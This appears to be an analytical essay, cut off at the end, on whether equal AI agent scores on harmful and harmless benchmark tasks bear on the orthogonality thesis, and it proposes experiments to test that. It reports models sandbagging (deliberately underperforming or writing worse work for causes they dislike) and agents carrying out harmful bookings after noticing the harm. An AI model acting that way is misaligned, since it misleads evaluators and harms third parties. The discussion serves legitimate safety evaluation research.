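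The scores don't support the claim that intelligence doesn't push agents towards moral goals. If greater intelligence did make a model care about people, the model would presumably start to refuse harmful tasks, and a non-refusal score leaves out the runs where it refuses. Counting refusals wouldn't settle the question either, since a model may refuse only because its developers trained it to.

The claim that a harmful agent could be just as capable is the closest to Bostrom's thesis. Inferring it from equal scores requires an argument that an agent able to do something on request could do it equally well if it wanted the result for its own sake.

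### From doing a task to wanting the result

Armstrong tries to provide this argument through the example of a person with a gun to their head. The person's final goal is to avoid being shot, but they will work hard at almost anything the gunman demands, and the gun doesn't change how intelligent they are. He then imagines a machine that combines both roles. A simple part measures progress towards some goal and punishes the rest of the machine when there is too little. The other part is intelligent and has survival as its main goal. The machine as a whole would pursue the simple part's goal with all the intelligence of the other part.

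Arbital makes a similar point with aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble figuring out how to make a lot of them, so an agent that simply liked paperclips should be able to follow the same reasoning.

Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* explains why the motive should make so little difference. To make as many paperclips as possible, an agent might need metal from other planets. That requires a space probe, the probe requires titanium, and the cart that carries the titanium requires rails. The agent would do nearly all its thinking about probes, carts and rails. An agent that wanted to hoard metal for its own sake would have to solve the same problems, and would save very little effort by not checking that its plans led to paperclips.

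These arguments are persuasive about individual steps in a plan, since an email to a forger is the same whether the agent wants to please a user or to help criminals. But an agent that pursues a final goal for years must also make sure that it, and any successor it builds, keeps pursuing that goal. Arbital accepts that if this were especially difficult for every goal except kindness to all sapient life, that would contradict the orthogonality thesis. A prompted agent never faces this difficulty, because the user sets its goal afresh each time.

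Test scores are more directly relevant to Armstrong's argument about "oracles", superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the world. A less intelligent agent with a harmful goal could ask an oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the most harmful one. Together, the agent and the oracle would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis therefore has to hold that nobody can repurpose a superintelligence's planning ability in this way.

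A current model that completes harmful tasks on request shows this kind of repurposing on a small scale, so its scores are weak evidence for the thesis. Someone who believes in convergence can argue that a far more intelligent system would recognise what the questions were for and refuse to help, and tests of today's models can't rule that out.

### Would a more general intelligence question its goals?

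Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who appeal to the thesis often use "intelligence" in two senses. They examine a common argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which makes the argument invalid.

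In the premise about goals, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, a broad, human-like ability that includes stepping back from a task and asking what matters. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may see that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

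An ordinary chess program is harmless because it considers only the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think of this could not also think that some things matter more than winning. They call the line between the two kinds of thought "arbitrary".

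In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that all intelligence is instrumental, and that the system could have such thoughts. Being able to consider an idea is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A highly intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to believe so. Likewise, a machine that cares only about winning at the board game Go can consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If the machine takes "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins", it will correctly conclude that killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same.

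Häggström also explains why such a machine would rarely change its goal. If a paperclip maximizer considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to, because it has no other standard. By that standard, switching is usually a mistake. But it would switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return, because switching would then lead to more paperclips.

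Some philosophers reject this reasoning. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. If that is right, an intelligent agent's goals may be less stable than Häggström expects, though they could change in any direction and need not become moral.

Häggström concedes that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips. That assumption would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any such agent that discovered them would act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds but gives it a probability above zero.

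The green-cheese reply has the same weakness. It works only if "bad" has no meaning beyond the machine's own goal, which a moral realist would deny. But Müller and Cannon show at most that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals, not that reflection would lead it to good ones.

Equal scores do little to settle this dispute because they support a claim both sides already accept, that instrumental intelligence can serve any goal. The two sides disagree about what an agent would do if it questioned its goal. On a benchmark that supplies the goal and grades only how well the agent achieves it, such questioning cannot raise the score, and an agent that decided halfway through that the task was wrong would lose marks.

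### Obliqueness

Intelligence might also influence goals without determining them. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's final goal as a point that moves as the agent revises it. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There could also be a limited number of resting places, which would give designers a limited choice of goals.

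In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor defends a position between the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, which Taylor calls "diagonal", that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. On the oblique view, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals but doesn't give all agents the same ones.

Taylor's main target is the strong form of the thesis, which Taylor restates in terms of the length of the program needed to specify an agent:

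length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

If this were right, a programmer could attach any goal to any mind with no extra difficulty. Taylor thinks some combinations of goal and mind are more natural than others, because a goal that reuses concepts the mind already has takes less additional code.

A change of concepts can also change a goal. Someone who wants to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and then stops believing in ghosts, has to decide what that wish now means. Taylor expects something similar to happen to a mind that comes to understand physics far better than we do. "Paperclip" is a useful category for a creature that handles paper but may be an awkward one for such a mind. Researchers have looked for a general way to translate old goals into new concepts, but Taylor finds their solutions unsatisfying.

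Taylor also argues that it is often impossible to tell an agent's goals from its beliefs by behaviour alone. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance of rain and would pay £10 to avoid getting wet, while Bob thinks there is a 40% chance and would pay £5. The expected cost of going out without an umbrella is £2 for each of them, so both will take one if they would pay less than £2 to avoid carrying it. An observer who saw only this couldn't tell who disliked rain more. Beliefs change as an agent becomes more intelligent, so if goals and beliefs can't be fully separated, some of what we call goals may change too. This argument is less convincing than the one about concepts, because Ann and Bob differ in what they want, and asking each of them how likely rain is would reveal the difference.

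Taylor largely accepts the example of the aliens who pay for paperclips but adds that a more intelligent person would form different beliefs about what the aliens would reward, and perhaps about what counts as a paperclip. Taylor roughly guesses that goals and intelligence are only "3 degrees off" from diagonal, but admits that it is unclear what question this answers, so it is hard to give the number any weight. Wei Dai points out in a comment that even if the number were right, superintelligent systems might still end up with different values, only some of them compatible with ours, so it would matter just as much which values they had.

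Comparing a model's scores on harmful and harmless tasks can't measure obliqueness, because the model's intelligence is the same on both. Obliqueness also gives no reason to expect a model to be worse at ordering a forged passport than at reporting a lost one. Similarly, a person's values may change a great deal between the ages of 20 and 40, but they can write a polite letter for a bad purpose at either age.

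### Possible and likely

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so the two could still be strongly correlated. The name can mislead readers because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Engineers could build a car without brakes, but nearly all cars have them because drivers want to be able to stop. Developers who can sell only well-behaved AI systems might likewise produce highly intelligent systems that nearly all have decent goals, even though other goals were possible.

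Bostrom doesn't expect all goals to be equally common. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. This is a claim about likelihood and needs its own evidence.

Arguments for possibility don't supply that evidence. One is that the range of possible minds is so vast that it must include some with almost any goal. Arbital's entry acknowledges that a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds may well be possible, but we would expect them to be rare, or bad at engineering. Armstrong's list of famous scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the murderer Ted Kaczynski, shows that great intelligence can accompany very different characters, but we would need a representative sample to find out whether intelligent people tend to be kinder.

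Equal scores on harmful and harmless tasks show that a model with a given level of skill can be put to harmful use, but not how often a model with that skill would have a harmful goal of its own. That depends on how people build and train such models, which task scores don't measure.

### When overlap is a confound

Whether skill overlap is a confound depends on what the comparison is meant to test. If the claim is that the skills used in a task can serve either harmful or harmless ends, overlap is the reason the claim is true, and it explains the equal scores without making them misleading. The choice of tasks still matters, because a benchmark whose harmful and harmless tasks use almost all the same skills can't show that competence is neutral where the overlap is small.

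If the orthogonality thesis means that intelligence doesn't lead to moral goals, skill overlap is a confound, because a compliant model would do equally well on harmful and harmless tasks that need the same skills even if the thesis were false.

Skill overlap partly supports the claim that a harmful agent could be just as capable as a harmless one, because it means the harmful agent could learn most of what it needed from harmless material. It doesn't show whether having a harmful final goal would make the agent worse at using what it had learned. To find that out, researchers would need to test an agent with such a goal.

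## What would each view of intelligence and goals predict?

Equal scores on harmful and harmless tasks support one view of intelligence and goals over another only if the other view made equal scores less likely. Skill overlap between the tasks can produce equal scores whichever view is correct, much as a street-washing lorry can wet the pavement whether or not it rained overnight. If the lorry comes before dawn every day, a wet pavement in the morning is no evidence of rain. If it comes only one day in five, a wet pavement is fairly good evidence, because it is certain after rain and has only a 20% chance after a dry night.

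### The likelihood ratio

When the lorry comes one day in five, the pavement is five times as likely to be wet after rain as after a dry night. This number is the likelihood ratio. For a piece of evidence E and two rival views, A and B, it is

P(E | A) / P(E | B)

where P(E | A) is the probability of the evidence if A is true. A ratio of 1 favours neither view. To update, we multiply the ratio by the odds we gave A against B beforehand. Someone who thought rain only a tenth as likely as a dry night, because it was August, should now think it half as likely.

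According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence supports A over B if it is more probable on A than on B, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Their absolute size doesn't matter. Hardly anyone would have predicted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's exact scores on AgentHarm's two sets of tasks, but if those scores were equally improbable on every view, the improbability cancels out of the ratio.

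The classical school of statistics rejects the law of likelihood, and Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) argues against it as an account of evidence. Some supporters apply the law only to hypotheses that give exact probabilities. They would apply it to "this coin lands heads 65% of the time" but not to "more than 65% of the time", because the probability of ten heads in a row depends on how much more. The coupling view has the same problem, because it predicts that a well-disposed agent will do worse at harmful tasks but not how much worse. Any likelihood ratio for it therefore depends on an amount that someone has to choose.

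### What the three views predict

Each view can predict both how often an agent refuses and how well it does when it tries. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) defines a model as capable of something, roughly, if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". An agent that has never done a harmful task may therefore be fully capable of it.

| View | Refusals of harmful tasks | Competence when the agent tries |
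|---|---|---|
| Neutrality view | No prediction | Equal, if the tasks are equally difficult and equally familiar |
| Coupling view | No firm prediction, though a well-disposed agent will probably refuse often | Lower on harmful tasks if the agent is well-disposed |
| Convergence view | More frequent once agents are intelligent enough | No difference |

The neutrality and convergence views make the same prediction about competence, so equal scores can't favour either. The two views are also compatible, because a sufficiently intelligent agent might come to care about people and still have skills that would serve any end.

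Among recent work, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* comes closest to giving the coupling view a mechanism. It argues that an intelligent agent has to ignore most of its options. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces around 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences of moves, far too many to check. In its account, living things cope because their values direct their attention to what matters, and the values that language models have learned do the same for the models. The paper concludes that forcing a model to maximise one quantity would make it less creative and less intelligent, even at achieving that goal.

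If this is right, a model might do badly at a harmful task because the necessary steps would never occur to it. In the paper's example, a model planning a paperclip factory would not think of using human flesh as a raw material. But the user usually supplies the harmful idea. A model that would never think of ordering a forged passport on its own doesn't have to if someone asks for one. A filter on attention also doesn't have to be moral. A chess program ignores nearly all bad moves without caring about anybody, and a swindler quickly notices which people are lonely. The argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to decide what is relevant, but not that it needs good values.

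### Why convergence doesn't predict clumsiness

The convergence view, which Armstrong traces to Gewirth, Kornai and Waser among others, is about what agents will come to want. An agent that followed Gewirth's principle of respect for others would refuse to order a forged passport, but the principle would not make it send the order to the wrong address.

Armstrong's definition of convergence also concerns goals. Under it, all superintelligent systems designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. He quotes an online commentator who asks how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. No one in the debate expects such a computer to start losing at chess, and the joke is about whether its goal would change.

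In another of Armstrong's arguments, a moral AI that loves humans agrees to pursue an unrelated goal for a day in return for something very good afterwards. The bargain would be pointless if the AI's kindness made it incompetent at everything else. Armstrong assumes it would pursue the goal well, and someone who believes in convergence has no reason to disagree.

Armstrong does, however, attribute to the convergence view a consequence that sounds like coupling. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions and choose among them. If only agents with certain goals can be superintelligent, Armstrong argues, they must "automatically lose this ability" when their goals change. But great intelligence and a cruel goal might fail to go together in either of two ways. The cruelty might damage the intelligence, as Armstrong describes, or the intelligence might end the cruelty.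 Gewirth and Waser need only the second. On their view, an agent that was about to become cruel would stay intelligent and reason its way out of cruelty.

### Do refusals test convergence?

The convergence view's prediction of changed goals is hard to test with refusals, because refusals change easily while a model's intelligence stays the same. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful agent tasks when they had no explicit safety check and no action for refusing. Adding both, without retraining, raised their refusal rates above 90%, though they also refused some harmless tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar effect from a basic instruction to refuse harmful requests, which raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 82.6% and Mistral Large 2's from 1.1% to 32.7%.

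A better test might be whether a model refuses more when it thinks for longer. Zhou and colleagues found a large effect on their office errands, in which the harm becomes clear only when the agent combines facts from different pages. General-purpose agents took the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of runs without extended thinking and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it.

But the convergence view isn't needed to explain this. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the same kinds of agent took the harmful action in only 1.1% to 22.0% of runs. They were already disposed to avoid the harm if they knew about it, and thinking probably helped them notice it. Noticing the harm didn't always stop them, though: one version of DeepSeek wrote down the conflict in its reasoning in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs and then confirmed the booking anyway.

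More intelligent models may refuse more often because they better understand what they are being asked to do, just as moral knowledge rises with capability, while their goals stay as training set them. The convergence view also predicts more refusals, so an increase does little to show which explanation is right.

### A worked example

The neutrality and coupling views differ on competence, and an example shows how much that difference depends on skill overlap. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities.

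Let C be an agent's score on harmless tasks and w the skill overlap, from 0 to 1. The rest of the harmful task, 1 − w, requires distinctively harmful know-how. Suppose that on the coupling view a well-disposed agent does as well as usual on the shared part but loses a fraction d of its score on the distinct part. Its score on the harmful task will be

wC + (1 − w)(1 − d)C = C − (1 − w)dC

The coupling view therefore predicts a gap of (1 − w)dC between the harmless and harmful scores. The neutrality view predicts no gap.

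Let C be 0.85 and d be 0.5, so that good values cost the agent half its score on the distinct part. Measured gaps also vary by chance and because no two sets of tasks match perfectly. Assume that these errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If a view predicts a gap g, the likelihood of observing no gap is then proportional to

e^(−g² / (2 × 0.10²))

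For the neutrality view, g is 0 and this equals 1. Dividing 1 by the coupling view's figure gives the likelihood ratio.

| Skill overlap (w) | Gap the coupling view predicts | Likelihood ratio for neutrality if no gap appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 1.02 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.255 | 26 to 1 |

Equal scores are stronger evidence for neutrality when the overlap in skills is smaller. Someone who began 50% confident in neutrality would be only 50.6% confident after seeing equal scores at an overlap of 0.95, but 96% confident after seeing them at 0.4.

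The same gap can favour opposite views at different levels of overlap. GPT-4o scored 5.7 points lower on AgentHarm's harmful tasks than on the harmless ones, a gap of 0.057. With an overlap of 0.95, the coupling view predicts a gap of 0.02 and neutrality predicts zero. The observed gap is closer to 0.02, so it favours coupling by 1.1 to 1. With an overlap of 0.4, the coupling view predicts a gap more than four times as large as the one observed, so the result favours neutrality by 6 to 1.

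If the standard deviation fell from 0.10 to 0.01, equal scores at an overlap of 0.95 would favour neutrality by nearly 10 to 1. That reduction would take about a hundred times as many tasks if the error came only from chance. Adding more tasks of the same kind won't reduce error that comes from the harmful tasks being slightly harder than their counterparts.

The formula also assumes that graders give partial credit, so an agent that fails at the distinct part loses only that part's share of the marks. If a grader counted only finished jobs, and nobody could finish without the distinct part, then good values that halved the agent's chance of getting through that part would also halve its chance of finishing, however small the part was. The predicted gap at an overlap of 0.95 would then be about 0.43 instead of 0.02. Partial credit therefore makes AgentHarm less sensitive to a gap caused by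 good values, although it helps the benchmark detect small differences in general skill.

### Runs that the score leaves out

A non-refusal score leaves out refusals, which are the runs that matter for the convergence view, so agents with very different goals can get the same score. An agent that has no objection to harming people might accept all 100 harmful tasks and score 80%. An agent that has come to care about people might refuse 95 of them, accept the other five because it hasn't understood what they are for, and also score 80%.

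The score can also mislead about competence, because the tasks an agent accepts may be easier or harder than those it refuses. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy harmful tasks, on which an agent would score 90%, and 40 difficult ones, on which it would score 50%. Its average over all 100 would be 74%. If it refuses 30 of the difficult tasks, its average on the rest rises to 84%. If it refuses 50 of the easy ones instead, its average falls to 58%. An agent that is equally good at harmful and harmless work, and so scores 74% on an equivalent harmless set, could therefore appear better or worse at harmful work.

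Refusal rates on AgentHarm vary between categories of harm, so the tasks a model accepts are not a random sample. This may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused most of the harmful tasks in Princeton's rerun, did better on the few it accepted than on the harmless set. Its higher score is not good evidence that it is more capable at harmful tasks than at harmless ones.

An agent can also change its mind partway through a task. Andriushchenko and colleagues check every message for a refusal, because some refusals come only after the agent has used several tools. If an agent finds the forger's address, realises what the email is for and stops, explaining why, its run is excluded from the non-refusal score. If it stops without explaining, the run stays in and lowers the average, so its decision to stop is counted as incompetence.

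Attack prompts reduce the number of missing runs, but they make the resulting runs less informative about the agent's values. If an agent completes a harmful task only under an attack, someone who holds the coupling view can say that the attack suppressed the good values that would have interfered. Models that comply without an attack avoid this problem. Mistral Large 2, for example, has unusually complete scores, but a model that agrees to nearly everything is a poor example of an agent with good values. The coupling view makes its prediction about agents with good values, and the agents that seem most likely to have them produce the fewest usable runs.

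### What equal scores count against

Equal scores can still be evidence against some versions of the coupling view. High overlap in skills protects the view only if good values don't affect the shared skills. A stronger version of the view predicts that an agent with good values would do everything less well when the purpose was harmful, including searching the web and writing emails. People sometimes behave like this. A clerk who hates an order may make spelling mistakes while carrying it out, even though he is trying to do it properly.

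If good values reduce an agent's score by a fraction d on every part of a harmful task, the predicted gap is dC, regardless of overlap. Even a 20% loss would produce a gap of 0.17 when C is 0.85. With the same error as before, observing no gap would favour neutrality over this view by about 4 to 1. Three independent comparisons with the same result would favour neutrality by 76 to 1. The true figure would be lower because real comparisons are not independent: the models learn from much of the same text, and the comparisons use the same tasks and graders. But AgentHarm supplies some evidence against this stronger view, provided that the models tested had good values and that those values still affected their behaviour during the runs.

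*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* claims that a model rebuilt around a single imposed goal would become less intelligent. Equal scores on harmful and harmless tasks don't test this claim, because a model that receives a harmful request keeps all the values it learned in training, along with whatever help they give it in deciding what is relevant.

### What a gap could mean

A lower score on harmful tasks would not establish the coupling view either, because it could also result from gaps in the training data. If the data lacked the distinctively harmful know-how that part of a task requires, even a model with no values would probably do badly on that part.

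This makes the coupling view hard to test. It predicts hardly any gap where overlap is high, and where overlap is low, a shortage of training data would also produce the large gap it predicts. In the illustrative task with an overlap of 0.4, a gap of exactly 0.255, as the coupling view predicts, favours that view by 26 to 1 if we ignore missing data. The ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1 if there is an even chance, whichever view is right, that missing data halves the agent's score on the distinct part, and if, on the coupling view, good values then halve what is left.

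If no gap appears, the same uncertainty makes almost no difference, and the result still favours neutrality by about 26 to 1. On tasks with low overlap, equal scores are much more informative than unequal ones, because a shortage of data can explain only the unequal scores.

Another possible cause is half-hearted compliance, as when GPT-4o wrote a post discouraging self-harm instead of encouraging it. An agent can also hide its reluctance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a model that answered dangerous questions incorrectly when told to, but readily answered them correctly under other instructions. Developers call this sandbagging. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to avoid it by helping as well as it can or making clear where it isn't helping. If Claude always did so, graders could separate its reluctance from its mistakes, but the document states what Anthropic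 wants and doesn't measure what Claude does.

Anthropic also looks for sandbagging in its tests of dangerous abilities. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of one check, in which another model read 1,000 transcripts for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, *Sandbagging* reports that 597 of the 1,000 transcripts came from a helpful-only version working on biology tasks, where refusals are more likely to lower the score. Reading transcripts can catch open reluctance but may miss a wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake.

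The harmful tasks may also be harder, since two tasks on the same topic can take different amounts of work. In a published run of the forged-passport task, the agent found no contact details on the first website and had to try a second. If the consular website gives its address straight away, the harmful task is one step longer for a reason unrelated to its aim. Harding and Sharadin make a related point with a man who claims he can spot forged Ming vases. Testing him on vases from another dynasty is useful only if the two kinds of forgery are similar enough.

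Finally, grading errors may explain a difference in scores. AgentHarm's grading functions sometimes miss a correct way of doing a task, for instance when the agent asks the user for more information. A careful agent may ask more questions before a suspicious job than before an ordinary one, and it would then lose marks for caution that a human client might not mind.

Testing helpful-only models removes much of the doubt about whether a model failed because it was reluctant, but other explanations remain. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running a harmful influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, so the company measured ability with a helpful-only version, which was still well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself. Unwillingness probably doesn't explain that result. But the model might be equally unable to run a lawful advertising campaign without supervision,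 and without a score for that task, its failure at the harmful one is no evidence for the coupling view.

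## Which tasks and experiments would tell the rival views apart?

If a harmful task and a harmless task require the same skills, we can learn little from equal scores. If they require different skills, a low score may mean only that the model's training data contained too little about the subject. A diagnostic task, meaning one on which the rival views predict clearly different results, has to avoid both problems.

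### What a diagnostic task requires

The harmful task should share few skills with harmless work, and researchers should measure the overlap instead of guessing it from job descriptions. They could give a helpful-only model extra training on the harmless task and see how much its score on the harmful task rises. If its score rose by 20 points on the harmless task and by 2 on the harmful one, the training would have taught little that the harmful task uses.

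The model should also have had as much opportunity to learn the harmful know-how as the harmless. Among real subjects, deceit and cruelty come closest to combining this equal exposure with low overlap in skills, since novels and histories are full of them.

The harmful and harmless tasks should be equally difficult. Researchers could adjust them until a helpful-only model does equally well on both, and then test the version with values. This check is rough, because a helpful-only model may keep some of the attitudes in the text it learned from. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) note that their helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3-mini still refused requests in some domains.

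Grading has to measure how well the agent did the job, and the grader shouldn't know what the job was for. Language models used as graders have their own preferences. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked coding agents to mark a spreadsheet of answers. One model had written all the answers, but the labels attributed them to several models. Every agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as the work of a more capable model, and Claude Code preferred answers labelled "Claude Opus 3" to answers labelled "GPT-4o". Such a grader might also give a well-written letter a lower mark because it is cruel.

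Failing to find a difference between two scores isn't enough to show that they are equal. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any gap larger than a limit chosen in advance. If the limit is 5 points, a measured gap of 1 point passes with a margin of error of 3 points but not with a margin of 10, because the true gap could then be as large as 11.

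Finally, the task has to be safe to run even if the agent succeeds. This can defeat the purpose of the test, because an agent that realises nobody can get hurt may have no reason to hold back.

### Five candidates

The table applies these requirements to five kinds of harmful task, each paired with the most similar harmless task. The entries are rough judgements based on common knowledge.

| Harmful task | Harmless twin | Low overlap | Equal exposure | Equal difficulty | Valid grading | Safe to run |
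|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised weapons knowledge | Toxicology | Partly: a few facts are distinct | No | Hard to arrange | Yes, for factual questions | No |
| Sustained deception | Acting | Partly | Roughly | Hard to arrange: audiences don't check an actor's story | Yes, if listeners report what they believe | Yes, with volunteers who agree to it |
| Coercion | Hostage negotiation | Probably not | Roughly | Unclear | Hard: simulated victims may give in too easily | Only with simulated victims |
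| Cruelty that depends on reading a victim | Therapy | Partly | No: people write more about helping | Unlikely: doing damage may be easier | Hard | Only with simulated victims |
| Open-ended pursuit of a harmful goal | Adversarial planning in games | Partly: choosing harmful subgoals is distinct | Yes, in an invented setting | Yes, in an invented setting | Yes, in a simulation | Yes, in a closed simulation |

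Specialised weapons knowledge is a poor test, though it looks like the obvious choice. A model can fail it simply because the relevant text was missing from its training data, as the data-filtering experiments showed. Running the full task would also be unacceptable.

Coercion and hostage negotiation may be too similar to tell the rival views apart. Both require someone to work out what the other person fears, what they want and what they will accept. The coercer has to make a threat believable, whereas the negotiator tries to calm the situation, but a good negotiator also needs to recognise a believable threat.

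Therapy and cruelty also both depend on understanding a person, but otherwise they differ more. The main difficulty is grading, because researchers can ask patients whether they feel better but can't ethically ask an agent to make real people feel worse. A simulated victim's responses depend on its designer and training data, so a high score might show only that the agent's behavior matched the simulation's assumptions about what hurts people.

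### Acting the villain

Acting is the closest harmless equivalent of a long deception, because an actor keeps up a false identity with everyone's consent. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models play good and bad characters. It used 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The prompt described the model as an expert actor and included a profile of the character and a scene to continue. Another model then took off points for anything out of character.

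The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a wary contest between two schemers into a shouting match. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help.

This resembles what the coupling view predicts, and exposure doesn't explain it well. Villains make up only 2.6% of the portrayals in the larger collection the test came from, but egoists make up 27.5%, slightly more than paragons at 23.6%. If that collection even roughly resembles the fiction in models' training data, models have trained on many portrayals of egoists and still play them half a point worse.

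Difficulty may explain more of the drop than safety training, which is the explanation Yi and colleagues give. A manipulative character is harder to play than a brave one because it has to say one thing and want another. Yi and colleagues point out that manipulative, deceitful and selfish characters lose many points, but loyal paragons lost about as many on average as manipulative villains (3.43 and 3.39), and safety training doesn't teach models to avoid loyalty. The models also played some cruel characters almost perfectly, such as Monsieur Bamatabois, an arrogant dandy in *Les Misérables*, whose average penalty was only 0.28.

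Yi and colleagues tested only finished models. To find out whether safety training caused the drop, they would have needed to test the same models before that training.

### Pursuing a harmful goal without instructions

The open-ended task comes closest to meeting all the requirements. In AgentHarm, the user supplies the harmful goal and often most of the steps, whereas in an open-ended task the agent receives only the goal. It has to choose its next aim and judge its progress by a standard that counts other people's suffering as success. If a well-disposed model performs badly because harmful steps don't occur to it, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* proposes, it should perform badly on this task.

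Strategy games require similar planning against an opponent, but their rules fix what counts as winning. Researchers could vary this in a simulated town where each resident likes either noise or quiet. They would tell one agent to make the residents as happy as possible and another to make them as miserable as possible. Both agents would have to find out what each resident likes and then move the noisy workshops. Moving a workshop towards a house takes as much work as moving it away, so neither goal is harder.

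Suppose a model made 80% of the residents contented but could make only 50% of them miserable. Missing knowledge or extra difficulty would not easily explain the gap. Equal scores would be less informative, because the model might have treated the exercise as a game that didn't conflict with its values.

### Same job, different beneficiary

Another way to avoid the dilemma is to keep the task the same and change only who benefits. If an agent translates a passage worse when the translation will pay for something harmful, a lack of skill can't explain the difference.

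In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The instructions said that the best piece would win a competition and that a sponsor would then fund a particular cause. Three other models compared the pieces in pairs without knowing the cause.

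After Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals, work for a harmful cause won 40.5% of its comparisons with work for no stated cause. The gap was largest for grant summaries, where the harmful-cause work won 29.9%, and smallest for technical reports, where it won 46.9%, close enough to 50% that the difference could be chance. By comparison, work written after a strong appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time against work written without one.

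Distraction is an unlikely explanation, because harmless causes had no such effect. Zhou and Ackerman ranked each model's preferences by having it choose between pairs of outcomes, then offered it outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of the ranking. Writing done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, about what chance would produce, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing.

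The result seems to favour the stronger version of the coupling view, on which good values lower performance on every part of a harmful job. AgentHarm could easily miss such an effect, since its graders mostly check whether the agent took the right steps, not how well it wrote. But Zhou and Ackerman think the drop looks like sandbagging, and if the models weren't trying, it reflects their willingness. Adding the appeal for effort to the harmful condition would help distinguish these explanations. If the gap closed, the models had probably been holding back. If the appeal improved both kinds of work equally and the gap remained, the coupling view would gain some support.

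Betley and colleagues measured effort more directly. They told agents to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each agent tried before giving up, excluding refusals. Separately, they asked the models to rate how much they would like each recipient to get a donation. The ratings correlated with the number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are imprecise because there were fewer than 20 recipients.

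Pressing the same button again takes persistence rather than skill, but on a benchmark with unreliable tools, an agent that gives up early will score lower and may appear less competent. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried hardest when they could choose the recipient themselves, even though the recipients they chose were among those that users assigned in other runs. GPT-5.5 did not show this pattern. Scores on assigned tasks may therefore understate what some agents would do for an aim they chose themselves.

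Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, point out that a model can strategically underperform for its own goals only if its preferences affect its behavior. According to Zhou and Ackerman, that study found that preferences predicted refusal patterns and donation advice but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

### Before and after value training

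For tasks that require distinct know-how, researchers could compare a model's performance before and after the training that gives it good values.

| | Before value training | After value training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks | 80 | 79 | −1 |
| Harmful tasks | 60 | 45 | −15 |

The model was already 20 points worse at the harmful tasks before the training, perhaps because it had read less about them or because they were harder. Both causes are still present afterwards, so they don't explain the change. The 1-point fall on harmless tasks is the general cost of the training. The difference attributable to harm is

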